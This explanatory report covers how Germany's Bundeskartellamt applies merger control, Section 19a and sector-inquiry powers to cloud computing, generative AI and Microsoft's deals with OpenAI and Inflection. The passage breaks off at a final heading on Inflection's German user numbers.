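# The Bundeskartellamt on cloud and generative AI markets and Big Tech AI partnerships

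## The authority and the legal tests it can apply to AI deals

The Bundeskartellamt is Germany's federal competition authority. It is based in Bonn and falls under the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs, but it works independently. Andreas Mundt has been its president since 2009. It describes cartel prosecution, merger control and the control of abusive conduct as its main tools. Its powers come from the German Competition Act (Gesetz gegen Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen, or GWB).

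In recent years the authority has examined cloud computing, generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and the deals that tie large technology companies to AI start-ups. It has published two merger cases on such deals, one on Microsoft's links with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT (2023), and one on Microsoft's links with the chatbot company Inflection (2024). It did not review the effects on competition in either case, because the start-up did too little business in Germany at the relevant time. A government bill of August 2026 would loosen the requirement that a start-up do enough business in Germany.

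### What merger control does

Under merger control, the authority reviews deals before they take effect. Companies must notify it of a planned deal if the deal is a concentration, their turnover exceeds the statutory thresholds, no exception applies and the deal does not fall under EU merger control (The Legal 500, *Comparative Legal Guide Germany Merger Control 2017*). A concentration is a link between companies that German law treats as a merger, and it can be much less than a full takeover.

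The ordinary thresholds depend on turnover in the last business year. The companies involved must now have more than 500 million euros worldwide between them, and in Germany one must have more than 50 million euros and another more than 17.5 million, according to the German law firm Heuking's briefing *Overview of the Draft Bill for the 12th GWB Amendment* (2026). Before 2021 the two German thresholds were 25 and 5 million euros, and companies notified more than 1,200 deals a year.

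Once companies have filed a deal, they may not close it until the authority clears it. The authority has one month to clear the deal or open a main examination, which few cases need. It prohibits a deal that would significantly impede effective competition, in particular one that would create or strengthen a dominant position. Companies must determine for themselves whether they have to file, and if they wrongly decide they don't, the authority can pursue them for closing without clearance.

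The merger rules apply only to deals that meet the thresholds, and the authority has no general power to call in other deals because they look harmful. This gives companies certainty, since they can check their position against figures, but it also lets some harmful deals escape review. In its bill for the 12th amendment of the GWB, *Entwurf eines Zwölften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Gesetzes gegen Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen* (2026), the federal government acknowledges that the authority cannot currently examine certain high-value takeovers that matter for competition.

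### Which links count as a concentration

The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2019), the German parliament's research service, list the four types of link between companies in Section 37(1) of the GWB: buying all or a substantial part of another company's assets, gaining control of it, buying a sizeable share in it, and forming any other link that allows significant influence on competition.

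Control means the possibility of decisive influence on a company's strategic behaviour. The Legal 500's *Merger Control Country Comparative Guide* mentions the appointment of senior management, the budget and the business plan, and notes that the assessment is similar to the European one. For shareholdings, the law sets thresholds of 25 and 50 per cent of capital or votes. The buyer's existing holding counts towards these thresholds, as Niggemann and Buntscheck explain in their legal commentary, so a rise from 20 to 26 per cent is a concentration, but a rise from 26 to 40 per cent is not one under this test.

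Material competitive influence, the weakest form of concentration on the list, has no fixed percentage threshold. According to Chambers' *Merger Control 2023* (2023), a guide for practitioners, it covers stakes below 25 per cent if they let the buyer influence the target's commercial policy and so its behaviour in the market. German law goes further than EU law, which requires control. A 15 per cent stake in an AI developer, with enough additional rights to influence its commercial decisions but not determine them, could be a concentration under German law but not under the EU Merger Regulation.

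Merger control may not cover the purchase of a young technology company's assets. German courts traditionally required the assets to carry a market position that passes to the buyer, and a laboratory with no product on sale has no such position. The Bundeskartellamt and its Austrian counterpart, the Bundeswettbewerbsbehörde, address this problem in their joint guidance paper, *Leitfaden Transaktionswert-Schwellen für die Anmeldepflicht von Zusammenschlussvorhaben* (2022). They doubt that the old case law still holds after the 2017 amendment to the GWB, and think it could be enough that the assets may affect the buyer's future position. Otherwise, they argue, merger control would cover buying all the shares in a biotechnology start-up but not buying the rights to its one promising drug. They extend the argument to licences over research results. The same reasoning applies easily to AI, but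 the guidance does not bind the courts, and the Bundeskartellamt has left the question to be decided case by case.

Staff are even harder to fit into the list. In an acqui-hire, a company takes over another's staff, often with a licence to its technology, without buying its shares. According to a legal analysis on LexBlog, the authority used to be reluctant to act in such cases. In 2017 it prohibited the ticketing company CTS Eventim from buying the booking agency Four Artists, but it took no action when most of the agency's employees later moved to an Eventim subsidiary. It did find a concentration in the Inflection case, where the hiring was combined with rights to the start-up's technology. No court has reviewed that finding, and it gives little guidance on hiring alone.

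The table applies the four tests to the three usual kinds of AI deal.

| Link under Section 37(1) | Partnership without shares | Minority stake | Acqui-hire with licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All or a substantial part of the assets | Only if important assets or rights pass to the partner | No | Possible |
| Control | Only if the contracts give decisive influence | Only with strong additional rights | Possible, if the buyer in effect takes over the business |
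| 25 or 50 per cent of capital or votes | No | Yes, on reaching either mark | No |
| Material competitive influence | Possible, but harder to show without a shareholding | Yes, even below 25 per cent, if it gives influence on commercial policy | Possible, if the old company carries on |

So German law has room for most AI deals at this stage. The thresholds are the narrower gate.

### The transaction value threshold

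In 2014 Facebook bought the messaging service WhatsApp for about 19 billion dollars. The deal fell below even the low German thresholds of the time because WhatsApp had hardly any turnover. The case showed that a test based on turnover can miss the purchase of a company that is worth billions because of its users or technology but does not yet earn much.

The legislature responded in 2017 with Section 35(1a) of the GWB, which brings high-priced deals under merger control even if the target has little turnover. Guidance from the authority and the Bundeswettbewerbsbehörde explains that a high price for a company with low sales is often a sign of an innovative idea with great market potential, and that a market leader may buy such a company early to absorb it, change what it does or close it down. Lawyers call a purchase made to close the target down a "killer acquisition". The government bill,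 as printed by the Bundestag, could only estimate from incomplete historical information how many deals the new rule would catch, and it put the cost to business at 420,000 euros.

Under present law a deal falls under the threshold if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The companies involved together had worldwide turnover of more than 500 million euros in the last business year.
2. One of them had turnover of more than 50 million euros in Germany.
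3. Neither the target nor any other company involved had more than 17.5 million euros there.
4. The consideration, roughly the price, is worth more than 400 million euros.
5. The target has substantial operations in Germany.

A buyer of Microsoft's size meets the first two conditions by itself. The third only separates this test from the ordinary rule, under which the parties must file regardless of the price if a second company has more than 17.5 million euros of German turnover. Whether an AI deal by such a buyer meets the test therefore depends almost entirely on the price and the target's business in Germany. The 2026 bill would raise the turnover thresholds but leave the 400 million euro price threshold unchanged. In every merger case, the GWB covers only restraints of competition that have effects in Germany.

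#### Valuing the consideration

The consideration covers every asset and other benefit with a monetary value that the seller receives from the buyer in connection with the deal. In their guidance, the two authorities include cash, shares, property, licences, payments for a promise not to compete, and any interest-bearing debt the buyer takes on. They exclude lawyers' fees and bank commissions. They do not divide the sum by country, so payments that relate only to foreign markets count in full.

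Many technology deals defer part of the price. The parties must then convert later payments into their value on the day of closing, and weight uncertain ones by their probability. The guidance works through a payment of 10 million euros, due in three years with a probability of 85 per cent, at a discount rate of 10 per cent:

10 million × 0.85 × 1/(1.10)³ ≈ 6.39 million euros

If the buyer pays in listed shares, their value is the average market price over the three months before notification, weighted by trading volume. If the shares have no liquid market, as is normal for a start-up, the parties may use any recognised valuation method that assumes the business will continue. If the value rises above 400 million euros before closing, the parties may then have to file, but a rise after closing has no effect.

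When an investor builds up its stake in stages, the calculation excludes shares it already owns, so an investor moving from 25 to 51 per cent counts only the price of the additional 26 per cent. But the parties must add up purchases that belong together economically, such as two blocks of 13 per cent that the investor buys from different owners in quick succession to reach a majority.

Licence payments are harder to classify. If the seller keeps the rights and only allows the buyer to use them, as in many acqui-hires, the authorities decide case by case whether the payments are part of the consideration. The guidance does not discuss computing credits, which cloud companies often supply to AI start-ups as part of an investment. These credits have a monetary value, so it would be odd to ignore them under the wide definition.

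#### Measuring business in Germany

For the last condition, the authorities look for a measure of activity that is customary in the industry and hard to manipulate. For digital services, this is usually the number of users, such as monthly active users (people who use a service at least once in a given month), daily active users or unique website visitors. The authorities count activity where the customer is located, so an office in Germany is not enough by itself, and a service without one can still qualify.

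The service can be free. The company may collect users' data, show them advertising or plan to charge later. Freshfields' *Revised guidance on the Austrian and German transaction value threshold*, a law firm's commentary, notes that the authorities are also willing to count indirect customers, meaning people who use the target's service through another company's product. An AI developer whose model runs inside other firms' applications could therefore have more business in Germany than its own customer list shows, though the guidance was not written with such models in mind.

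The law does not specify how large a company's operations in Germany must be to count as substantial. In one of the guidance's examples, a communications app with a million users in Germany qualifies, but the authorities do not treat that figure as a general minimum. Where turnover is a fair measure of a company's position and potential, the authority will not regard operations below 17.5 million euros as substantial. An established maker of special motors with 2 million euros of German sales would therefore not meet the test, even at a price above 400 million euros. Low turnover does not rule out substantial operations if the product has only just come out or if sales are not central to the market.

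Research can also count if it is expected to lead to something the company can sell in Germany. The research must also take place in Germany, or the company must already be preparing to enter the German market, for example by hiring sales staff. The authorities then look at the number of researchers, the budget or the patents. Basic research does not normally qualify, and it is unclear whether training a foundation model, a large AI model on which others build applications, would.

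The domestic operations must exist when the deal closes. The ministry's first draft of the 2017 rule also covered "expected" activity, but the final law dropped the word, and the authorities concluded that future business was not enough. For AI start-ups, this is the most consequential point in the guidance, because the large investment may come years before the product. Parts of the guidance are outdated because, according to Noerr's *Competition Outlook 2026*, the Federal Court of Justice has since significantly lowered the requirements for substantial domestic operations.

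### Powers that do not depend on a merger

If a deal falls outside merger control, the authority can still act against what the companies do afterwards. Since 2021, Section 19a of the GWB has given it a special power over the largest digital companies, which Heuking's *ARC Digitalisation Act* describes as a tool against "super market dominators". This power does not allow it to block acquisitions. The authority must first establish that a company is of paramount significance across markets, considering its dominance in individual markets, its finances, its reach into neighbouring markets, its data and its importance for other firms' access to customers and supplies. The designation lasts five years from when it becomes final, and Microsoft is among the companies that have one. The authority can then prohibit conduct listed in the statute, which the federal justice ministry publishes. The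 list includes favouring one's own services, obstructing interoperability and tying one service to another in a market where the company can expand quickly, even if it is not yet dominant there. The tying provision could cover an AI assistant that comes automatically with office software. A company that claims an objective justification for its conduct has to prove it.

The ban on anti-competitive agreements in Section 1 applies to companies of any size. It covers agreements and coordinated conduct that aim to restrict competition or have that effect, so it could cover a clause that obliges an AI developer to buy computing power from only one cloud provider. Such a clause could still be legal, because Section 2 exempts agreements that improve production or promote technical progress, as long as consumers receive a fair share of the benefit, the restriction is indispensable and the companies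 cannot eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products. A cloud provider would presumably argue that it could not finance a model without some assurance that it would run the model.

Section 19 forbids the abuse of a dominant position. The law presumes that a company is dominant if its market share is at least 40 per cent, and that a group of up to three companies is dominant if their combined share is at least 50 per cent. The group can rebut this by showing that its members really compete with each other. Abuse includes treating similar customers differently without good reason. It also includes refusing to give a rival access to data, networks or other infrastructure for a reasonable fee, if the rival objectively needs that access and the refusal threatens to eliminate competition in a neighbouring market. An AI developer cut off from computing power might rely on this rule,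 but it would have to show that no other supplier could meet its needs. Section 20 applies a less demanding test for companies that depend on a stronger partner and have no reasonable alternative, and it expressly includes dependence on another company's data.

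## How the authority thinks power in cloud carries over into AI

The authority is concerned that the leading cloud computing companies could use their strength to dominate AI as well. Cloud computing means renting computing power, storage and software hosted in another company's data centres. The largest providers, known as hyperscalers, are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud.

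In its activity report for 2023 and 2024, the Bundeskartellamt (2025) sees AI partly as an opportunity, because small start-ups have built promising models and bring some competition to markets that a few large digital companies otherwise dominate. But some of these large companies already hold much of the supply chain, including chips, cloud services and the data that developers need to train models. The authority thinks that their lead in data and computing power helps them develop AI and that smaller rivals could come to depend on them.

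The authority has published its views on AI mostly in reports, press statements and interviews with Mundt, which have no legal effect. Its formal decisions on Microsoft, Amazon and Google under Section 19a, the special rule for the largest digital companies, address only some of the same issues.

### The AI supply chain, layer by layer

#### Chips

When Mundt presented the authority's annual report in June 2024, he said that the chip designer Nvidia and Big Tech accounted for two-thirds of global AI investment, according to *AI as an accelerant for market concentration*, an article in the German financial newspaper Börsen-Zeitung. He saw a risk of further concentration at several stages, from chips to the front end, the part of a service that users see. The Bundeskartellamt's press release on the report included a similar warning about digital markets.

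In his reported remarks, Mundt does not explain how strength in chips leads to strength in cloud. He presumably means that AI data centres need very large numbers of specialised chips, so the companies with the most capital can build the most capacity. But the investment figure is weak evidence for this, because it measures spending rather than control over the supply of chips, and it combines Nvidia with cloud companies that are its customers.

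#### Cloud and computing power

In a January 2025 interview with the competition law journal GCR, *A Q&A with Andreas Mundt*, Mundt called cloud the infrastructure for AI and said it was difficult to imagine a successful large language model that did not rely on hyperscalers. According to Clifford Chance's *Highlights of German Antitrust Law Enforcement in 2024/25* (2025), the authority's annual report for 2024/25 describes German start-ups as dependent on the largest digital companies for platforms and computing power.

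An AI developer needs computing power to train a model and then to run it for customers. If it rents that power from a hyperscaler that also offers AI models, its supplier is also its competitor. The supplier could raise prices, give its own models priority when capacity is short, or ask for a stake in the developer's business. The authority has warned of such dependence in general terms, but it has not published a case in which a cloud provider did any of these things to an AI developer.

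Lock-in could make the problem worse. Customers who have stored their data with a cloud provider and adapted their software to its systems often find it hard to leave, which gives them a reason to use that provider's AI services too. Mundt has said the authority is examining whether AWS, Google Cloud and Azure exploit their market position and these lock-in effects, according to *Cloud Giants Face Antitrust Scrutiny*, a short news item from osna.fm. The authority has not published an answer.

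In April 2024 the Federal Court of Justice upheld Amazon's designation under Section 19a, which applies to the company as a whole and is now valid until April 2029. According to the Bundeskartellamt, the court counted cloud services among the many connected businesses that give Amazon its position. But the court confirmed Amazon's dominance in the market for online marketplace services for traders, so the judgment does not establish that AWS dominates cloud computing.

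#### Data

Large digital companies also have data that a start-up cannot easily obtain. According to osna.fm's *AI Competition Concerns Emerge in Europe*, Mundt told the newspaper Handelsblatt that companies like Google and Meta have an advantage in cloud, data and capital. Google gets data from its search engine and YouTube, and Meta gets it from its social networks. This data can help a company train better models, which can then attract more users, who produce more data.

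The Amazon judgment gives some support to the first part of this argument. The court found that Amazon has outstanding access to data that matter for competition, because it can combine information on consumers, business customers and products from many sources. It considered both the amount and quality of the data important. But the court was assessing Amazon's position across markets, and its finding does not show how much these data improve an AI model.

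The authority has already limited how some companies combine data. In 2023, Google committed to give users a real choice about whether it may process their data across services. Meta now lets users decide whether to link services such as Facebook and Instagram. Both cases show that the authority can act on a data advantage before it extends to another market, although neither case was about training AI.

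Smaller companies can also try to catch up by sharing data. The authority is watching companies that pool data to train AI models, according to *Bundeskartellamt nimmt Apple und Amazon weiter ins Visier* (Nicolas, 2026), an article on the 2025/26 annual report. Such projects could help firms that have too little data of their own, but competitors that work together must still comply with the ban on anti-competitive agreements.

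#### Foundation models

For foundation models, the authority is mainly worried about partnerships. It notes in its activity report that large digital companies increasingly buy stakes in young AI companies or cooperate with them, and that German merger control does not cover every such deal. A partnership can give the developer money and computing power, while the cloud company gains access to the model. The cloud company can then sell the model to its cloud customers and build it into its software, and so become strong in AI without developing the best model itself.

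Mundt has since acknowledged some rivalry among foundation models. In a 2026 assessment, the Centrum für Europäische Politik (cep), a German think tank, similarly found that foundation models had become more competitive, but that computing power was still the main bottleneck.

This counts against the simplest version of the authority's argument, in which whoever controls the cloud ends up controlling the models. The concern about dependence remains, because several developers can compete hard with each other and still rent their computing power from the same three companies. If computing power is scarce and good models are not, the cloud companies may even keep more of the profit.

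#### Applications

In 2024 Mundt argued that AI could change the role of the large platforms, which had been gatekeepers controlling how other companies reach users. He expected closed ecosystems through which other companies could not reach users at all, leaving consumers with less choice. For instance, an AI assistant that answers a question itself does not need to send the user to another company's website.

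The authority has not tested this prediction in a case on generative AI. Its closest case concerns an older product, Google's voice assistant. For the screens in vehicles, Google offered carmakers Google Maps, the Play app store and Google Assistant only as a package. It also gave some carmakers a share of advertising revenue if they installed no competing assistant, and required licensees to set Maps and Assistant as defaults.

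The authority's preliminary view was that this broke several rules in Section 19a. Carmakers are willing to install only a few services with the same function, so rivals would lose sales even if their products were good. Most drivers would use the default, which gives carmakers even less reason to offer an alternative. The authority also noted that Google could expand quickly in cars because its services already reached many people elsewhere.

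Google agreed to license the services separately, drop the requirements on defaults and make its services work with those of other providers. The authority made these commitments binding in April 2025, which ended the case without a final finding of abuse.

### The expert group and the 2026 annual report

In June 2025 the authority invited representatives of business and academia to an expert group on AI and competition. According to Shoosmiths' *AI and competition law* (2025), they discussed the difficulties smaller cloud providers face, competition among foundation models, data as a barrier to entry, cooperation between AI and cloud companies, and the development of applications for businesses and consumers. Noerr's *Private enforcement against digital companies in Germany on the rise* (2026) mentions the danger that a few large companies could control key stages of the supply chain.

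After the meeting, the authority warned that Big Tech's presence across markets could make smaller rivals dependent on it for cloud services and data. According to MLex's *AI markets must stay open in view of Big Tech's clout* (2025), Mundt said it was essential to identify possible abuses early and keep AI markets open. The authority said it was monitoring developments closely, but it did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

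The annual report for 2025/26, published in June 2026, takes a similar view. As Nicolas describes it, the authority believes that AI services are changing competition in many markets and could entrench existing positions of power. The report refers to the expert group's discussion of AWS, Microsoft and Google. The authority also plans to use more AI in its own investigations.

The Bundeskartellamt's cases are decided by its decision divisions, most of which are responsible for particular industries. In 2025 the authority transferred cloud and AI to the 7th Decision Division. The federal government's coalition agreement also provides for a commission of experts on AI and competition at the economics ministry.

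In October 2024 the G7 competition authorities adopted a joint statement on AI, with principles that include fair competition, open access to markets and sufficient choice, according to the Bundeskartellamt's *G7 competition summit in Rome*. These principles are general enough that each authority can decide which conduct to pursue.

### The Microsoft designation

The authority's most important formal decision on this subject was to designate Microsoft under Section 19a on 30 September 2024. The Bundeskartellamt's press release, *Microsoft also subject to extended abuse control pursuant to Section 19a GWB* (2024), explains how Microsoft's products reinforce each other.

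Microsoft has long dominated PC operating systems with Windows, and it also has very strong positions in server operating systems and office software. Over time it moved many of these products to the cloud, where Azure plays a leading role alongside AWS. Customers can get most of what they need from Microsoft, and the products are technically connected, which gives Microsoft an advantage over companies that sell only one of them.

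The authority also found that Microsoft can enter new markets and quickly become strong there. Its example is Teams, the software for video calls and collaboration at work. Microsoft's financial resources have also helped it build strong positions in gaming with Xbox and in professional networking with LinkedIn.

The press release applies this reasoning to AI. Microsoft uses its AI assistant, Copilot, in many of its products. Its strong position in cloud allows it to form partnerships with innovative AI developers such as OpenAI, offer their models on Azure and integrate them into its own software. This is the clearest account the authority has given of how strength in cloud carries over into AI, and it comes from a formal procedure, unlike Mundt's remarks in interviews.

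Other software companies depend on Microsoft too, because their products have to work well with its systems. They must follow conditions that Microsoft sets, and Microsoft often competes with them. A company that sells an AI assistant for office work could be in this position, because the assistant has to work with the documents and programs customers already use.

The press release on the designation describes Microsoft as dominant in PC operating systems, but says only that it has a leading role in cloud and AI. The authority did not find that Microsoft had abused its position through Azure, Copilot or its partnership with OpenAI. For five years, the decision allows the authority to prohibit certain practices, but it does not itself prohibit any.

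The authority can use the power against Microsoft as a whole, including products not covered by the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), which sets special rules for large platforms. At the time, the DMA covered only Windows and LinkedIn among Microsoft's products. The authority had not yet decided whether to open proceedings on specific practices. A few months later, GCR asked Mundt whether he would tackle Microsoft's conduct in cloud. He said that the authority had looked at cloud thoroughly during the designation and that competition agencies were examining the subject, but he did not announce a case.

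### The sector inquiry power and the calls to use it

The authority can also investigate a whole industry without suspecting any particular company. Until 2023 such a sector inquiry usually ended with a report. Section 32f of the GWB now lets the authority impose remedies afterwards, even if no company has broken the law.

It must do this in three steps:

1. It completes a sector inquiry and publishes a report.
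2. It formally finds a significant and lasting disruption of competition. The disruption must have existed for three years and be likely to continue for at least two more, and the authority's other powers must appear insufficient to end it.
3. It orders specific companies to take measures against the disruption. As a last resort, it can make a company sell parts of its business, but further conditions then apply.

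Companies can appeal the finding and the remedies, and appealing the remedies suspends them. Mundt told GCR that this makes the procedure extremely resource-intensive. He wanted to use it in complex industries with few companies, where they might coordinate without an explicit agreement or where a strong company has grown through deals too small for merger control. His examples were fuel and waste management.

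In March 2025, the authority opened its first case on a disruption of competition under Section 32f, in the wholesale fuel market. The Higher Regional Court of Düsseldorf has since halted the investigation, according to the law firm SZA's newsletter, *Client Briefing Antitrust* (2026). This makes Section 32f a less certain route to remedies in other industries.

Section 32f also lets the authority require a company, after a sector inquiry, to notify it of mergers below the usual thresholds. SZA's *Major Developments in German Competition Law in the Second Half of 2025* reports that the authority imposed this duty for the first time in that period. An inquiry into AI could therefore lead to closer control of future deals, including AI partnerships, even if the authority ordered no other remedy.

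The British legal organisation Foxglove and 13 other civil society groups have asked for such an inquiry. They argue that Big Tech will dominate generative AI because developers depend on its cloud services. In Foxglove's *Germany competition regulator says its "crucial to identify potential abuses"*, they suggest making Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, give up their cloud businesses, or barring companies from owning both foundation models and the cloud platforms they run on. They also suggest requiring generative AI to be made available on all the large platforms.

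In reply to the German press, the authority said that Big Tech holds large parts of the technology, including essential cloud infrastructure, and that smaller competitors could become dependent or locked in. It said it was crucial to identify potential abuses early and keep AI markets open. The authority had said something similar after the expert group meeting, and it did not promise in its reply to open an inquiry.

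The campaigners are right that waiting is risky, because a company that has built its products around one provider may not be able to leave later. But the legal test would be hard to meet. The authority could probably show a disruption over three years more easily in cloud than in foundation models, a young market where the leading companies still compete. It would also have to explain why its powers under Section 19a were not enough, given that it has already designated Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft.

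Breaking up the cloud companies seems even less likely. When GCR asked Mundt about splitting up Google's advertising business, he said selling some parts of it might help, but the Bundeskartellamt would not be the one to break up the company. He thought this would need the European Commission and the support of member states. For cloud, he said he would instead support an initiative to build a European system that could compete with the American hyperscalers.

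There is no sign that the authority has opened a sector inquiry or a conduct case specifically on cloud or AI. The Bundeskartellamt's 2024 annual report, *Jahresbericht 2023/24*, lists inquiries into fuel, charging stations for electric cars and several other subjects, but none into cloud or AI. In December 2025, Clifford Chance's *Germany antitrust landscape in 2025* still described the two as possible areas for early exploration in 2026. The main cases that Nicolas names from the June 2026 annual report concern other matters, such as Amazon's control of traders' prices and Apple's rules on tracking by apps.

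### The European Commission's cloud examination

In November 2025, the European Commission also opened investigations into AWS and Azure under the Digital Markets Act (DMA). If it designates Amazon and Microsoft as gatekeepers for these services, both companies will have to follow the DMA's rules when providing them.

The DMA normally identifies gatekeepers by their size, including the number of people who use a service. This does not fit cloud well, because the direct customers are mostly businesses. The Commission can instead designate a service on qualitative grounds. *云中的看门人* ("Gatekeepers in the Cloud"), a paper from the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, proposes two ways to do so. The Commission could treat cloud and AI marketplaces as intermediaries between developers and customers, or it could count the people who use a hyperscaler's infrastructure indirectly through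 other companies' services.

The paper also suggests using the DMA to make switching between cloud providers easier, impose duties on the use of data, and stop hyperscalers from tying their services to their own login and access systems. These measures would address lock-in directly, but would do less to help an AI developer that can find enough computing power only at a hyperscaler.

The outcome also affects what the German authority can do. Only the Commission can enforce the DMA, although the authority may investigate possible breaches and support the Commission. Where the DMA does not cover a service or practice, the authority can still use Section 19a or ordinary competition law.

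Its cases against Google show how this division can work. In the case on combining data, the authority excluded the services the Commission had designated, dealt with more than 25 others, and aligned Google's commitments with the DMA. In the later case on maps and cars, some commitments concerned services the DMA already covered but went further than its rules, as Wolters Kluwer's *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2025* explains. The authority could therefore still act on practices the DMA leaves open, even if the Commission designates AWS and Azure. Google Cloud is not part of the two investigations.

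## How the authority judged Microsoft's deals with OpenAI and Inflection

The authority took up both cases on its own initiative after Microsoft had carried out the deals. It had to establish whether Microsoft should have notified it of them beforehand. If a company closes a notifiable deal without clearance, the contracts are invalid under civil law until the authority has reviewed the deal and let it stand. The Bundeskartellamt conducted 34 such reviews in 2023 and 2024, and discontinued every one it completed.

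### Microsoft and OpenAI

According to the UK Competition and Markets Authority's decision *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Microsoft invested 1 billion dollars in OpenAI in July 2019, an undisclosed sum in March 2021 and 10 billion dollars in January 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, two months before the third investment. Microsoft received an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology, though OpenAI could keep using it, and became OpenAI's only supplier of computing power.

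The Bundeskartellamt decided the case on 23 September 2023, according to its *Case summary of 15 November 2023* (2023), and announced the result on 15 November. It had to decide whether the partnership was a concentration and whether Microsoft had to notify it.

#### Influence from 2019 or 2021

In its press release *Cooperation between Microsoft and OpenAI currently not subject to merger control*, the Bundeskartellamt assumes that Microsoft gained material competitive influence over OpenAI in 2019, or in 2021 at the latest, when the companies deepened their partnership.

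The British evidence helps explain how Microsoft could have had such influence so early. The 2019 and 2021 contracts allowed Microsoft to appoint a director to the board of the non-profit that controls OpenAI, although it never did. The 2019 contracts also made Microsoft solely responsible for selling the technology the partnership produced. Microsoft acknowledged to the CMA that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. OpenAI at first denied this, but later described how Microsoft could put pressure on it.

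#### Why the timing decided the case

On the second question, the authority found that OpenAI's activities in Germany were not substantial until 2023, so Microsoft did not have to notify the earlier deals, regardless of how much it had paid.

| Date | Investment | Microsoft's influence | OpenAI's business in Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | 1 billion dollars | Probably began | Not substantial |
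| March 2021 | Undisclosed sum | Existed by now at the latest | Not substantial |
| January 2023 | 10 billion dollars | Already existed, and the authority found no deepening | Substantial |

A deal has to meet all the conditions of the transaction value threshold at the same time. When Microsoft gained influence over OpenAI in 2019 and 2021, OpenAI did too little business in Germany to qualify. By early 2023 OpenAI did enough business there, but Microsoft already had its influence.

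The third investment could still have created a duty to notify, because strengthening an existing link between two companies can count as a new concentration. The authority therefore examined how the contracts and the economic terms of the partnership had changed. It concluded that it could not assume the link had strengthened.

This is the most debatable step in the case. The 10 billion dollars made up about three-quarters of what Microsoft had invested by then, and a developer that depends so heavily on one investor may find it hard to refuse that investor. The CMA recognises such financial dependence as a possible source of influence, even without formal rights.

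Microsoft's formal rights did not grow with its investment. The 2023 contracts no longer let it appoint a director, and they limited its voting rights to those that typically protect financial investors. When Microsoft informed the CMA of these contracts in February 2023, the CMA, like the Bundeskartellamt, concluded that they had not changed Microsoft's position.

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI gave it a claim to profits up to a cap, and few voting rights. An analysis of the case on LexBlog puts the stake at 49 per cent. Buying ordinary shares on that scale would be a concentration under the separate test for shareholdings, but Microsoft's stake did not consist of ordinary shares. The German authority mainly examined whether the partnership gave Microsoft material competitive influence.

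#### What the decision left open

Microsoft's material competitive influence over OpenAI does not make them a single company, so the Bundeskartellamt pointed out that they must still comply with competition law when they cooperate.

Mundt also said the authority would have to examine the partnership again if Microsoft increased its influence. Two days after the announcement, the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to leave, and most of the staff threatened to accept unless the board brought Altman back. Altman returned within days, and most of the board was replaced.

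These events led the CMA to open an investigation in December 2023. It found that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but that Microsoft had not driven the events. The board had given Microsoft less than an hour's notice of the dismissal. In March 2025 the CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but did not control it.

In its activity report for 2023 and 2024, the German authority still wrote that a new examination might become necessary in future. LexBlog had expected one soon, because OpenAI now had substantial business in Germany and Microsoft seemed likely to become more involved.

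### OpenAI's recapitalisation in 2025

A new examination became more likely when OpenAI changed its legal form. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, which has ordinary shares but also pursues a public purpose. It completed the change in October 2025, and Microsoft received a stake of about 27 per cent.

There are good reasons to think that German merger control could apply. The stake exceeds the 25 per cent mark at which buying shares counts as a concentration, and unlike Microsoft's earlier rights, it consists of ordinary shares. OpenAI's business in Germany is also probably now large enough. Its worldwide revenue in 2024 was about 3.5 billion dollars, according to the CMA. If just over half a per cent of that came from Germany, OpenAI exceeded the ordinary turnover threshold of 17.5 million euros, and the authority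 would not need the transaction value threshold.

Microsoft had already had influence over OpenAI for years, so the authority would have to ask whether the recapitalisation strengthened that influence. Other changes had loosened the partnership. In October 2024 OpenAI raised 6.6 billion dollars, much of it from new investors. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up part of its exclusive right to supply OpenAI with computing power. For new capacity it kept only a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it the business first. OpenAI could then build data centres with other partners in the Stargate project.

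The authority's press release and activity report predate the recapitalisation, so they do not show whether the authority examined the new stake or whether Microsoft notified it.

### Microsoft and Inflection

In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all the employees of Inflection, an American start-up that had developed its own foundation model and the chatbot Pi. Inflection's two co-founders and members of their team formed a new division, Microsoft AI. Microsoft also agreed to provide funding and obtained a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's model, so Inflection could still use the model and license it to others.

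Microsoft's deal with Inflection was below the EU's turnover thresholds, but under Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation national authorities can refer some smaller deals to the European Commission. In July 2024 the Commission invited them to do so, and seven member states made requests, as Noerr's *Acqui-hire* (2024) explains. In September the European Court of Justice ruled in the Illumina/Grail case that an authority cannot refer a deal that it has no power to review itself. The member states withdrew their requests, and the Commission announced on 18 September that it would not take a decision. The Bundeskartellamt then examined whether it could review the deal under German law.

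#### Why hiring amounted to a takeover

The Bundeskartellamt examined Microsoft's contracts with Inflection and with Inflection's shareholders. Its press release on the case, *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024), concludes that hiring Inflection's workforce and obtaining rights to its key technology amounted to a de facto takeover. According to the activity report, the aim of these agreements was to take over Inflection's competitive position.

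A young AI company's value lies largely in its researchers and its model. Microsoft hired the people who had built Inflection's model and obtained the right to use it. Inflection remained a legal entity, but it had lost almost everyone who could develop its products further. Mundt similarly described acqui-hires as a way of transferring a company's competitive potential to the buyer through its skilled employees.

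The activity report bases this finding on Section 37(1) of the GWB but does not specify which of the four types of concentration applied. The reasoning is closest to the test for buying a substantial part of a company's assets, because a buyer of assets may also take over a market position without buying any shares. The lack of a more precise explanation makes it hard for other companies to tell how much of the Inflection deal they could copy without creating a concentration.

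#### The price

The Inflection deal met only some of the conditions of the ordinary turnover test, so the authority turned to the transaction value threshold and found that the consideration exceeded 400 million euros. Noerr sees the high price as evidence of Inflection's competitive potential, since the company still had little turnover.

The finding also suggests how the authority values an acqui-hire. Microsoft did not buy shares in Inflection, so the consideration must have been payments under the other agreements. The authority probably counted at least some of the licence payments, although Inflection kept the rights to its model. If it had counted only payments for assets that changed owner, companies could easily have avoided the threshold by paying for a licence instead.

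#### Too few users in Germany

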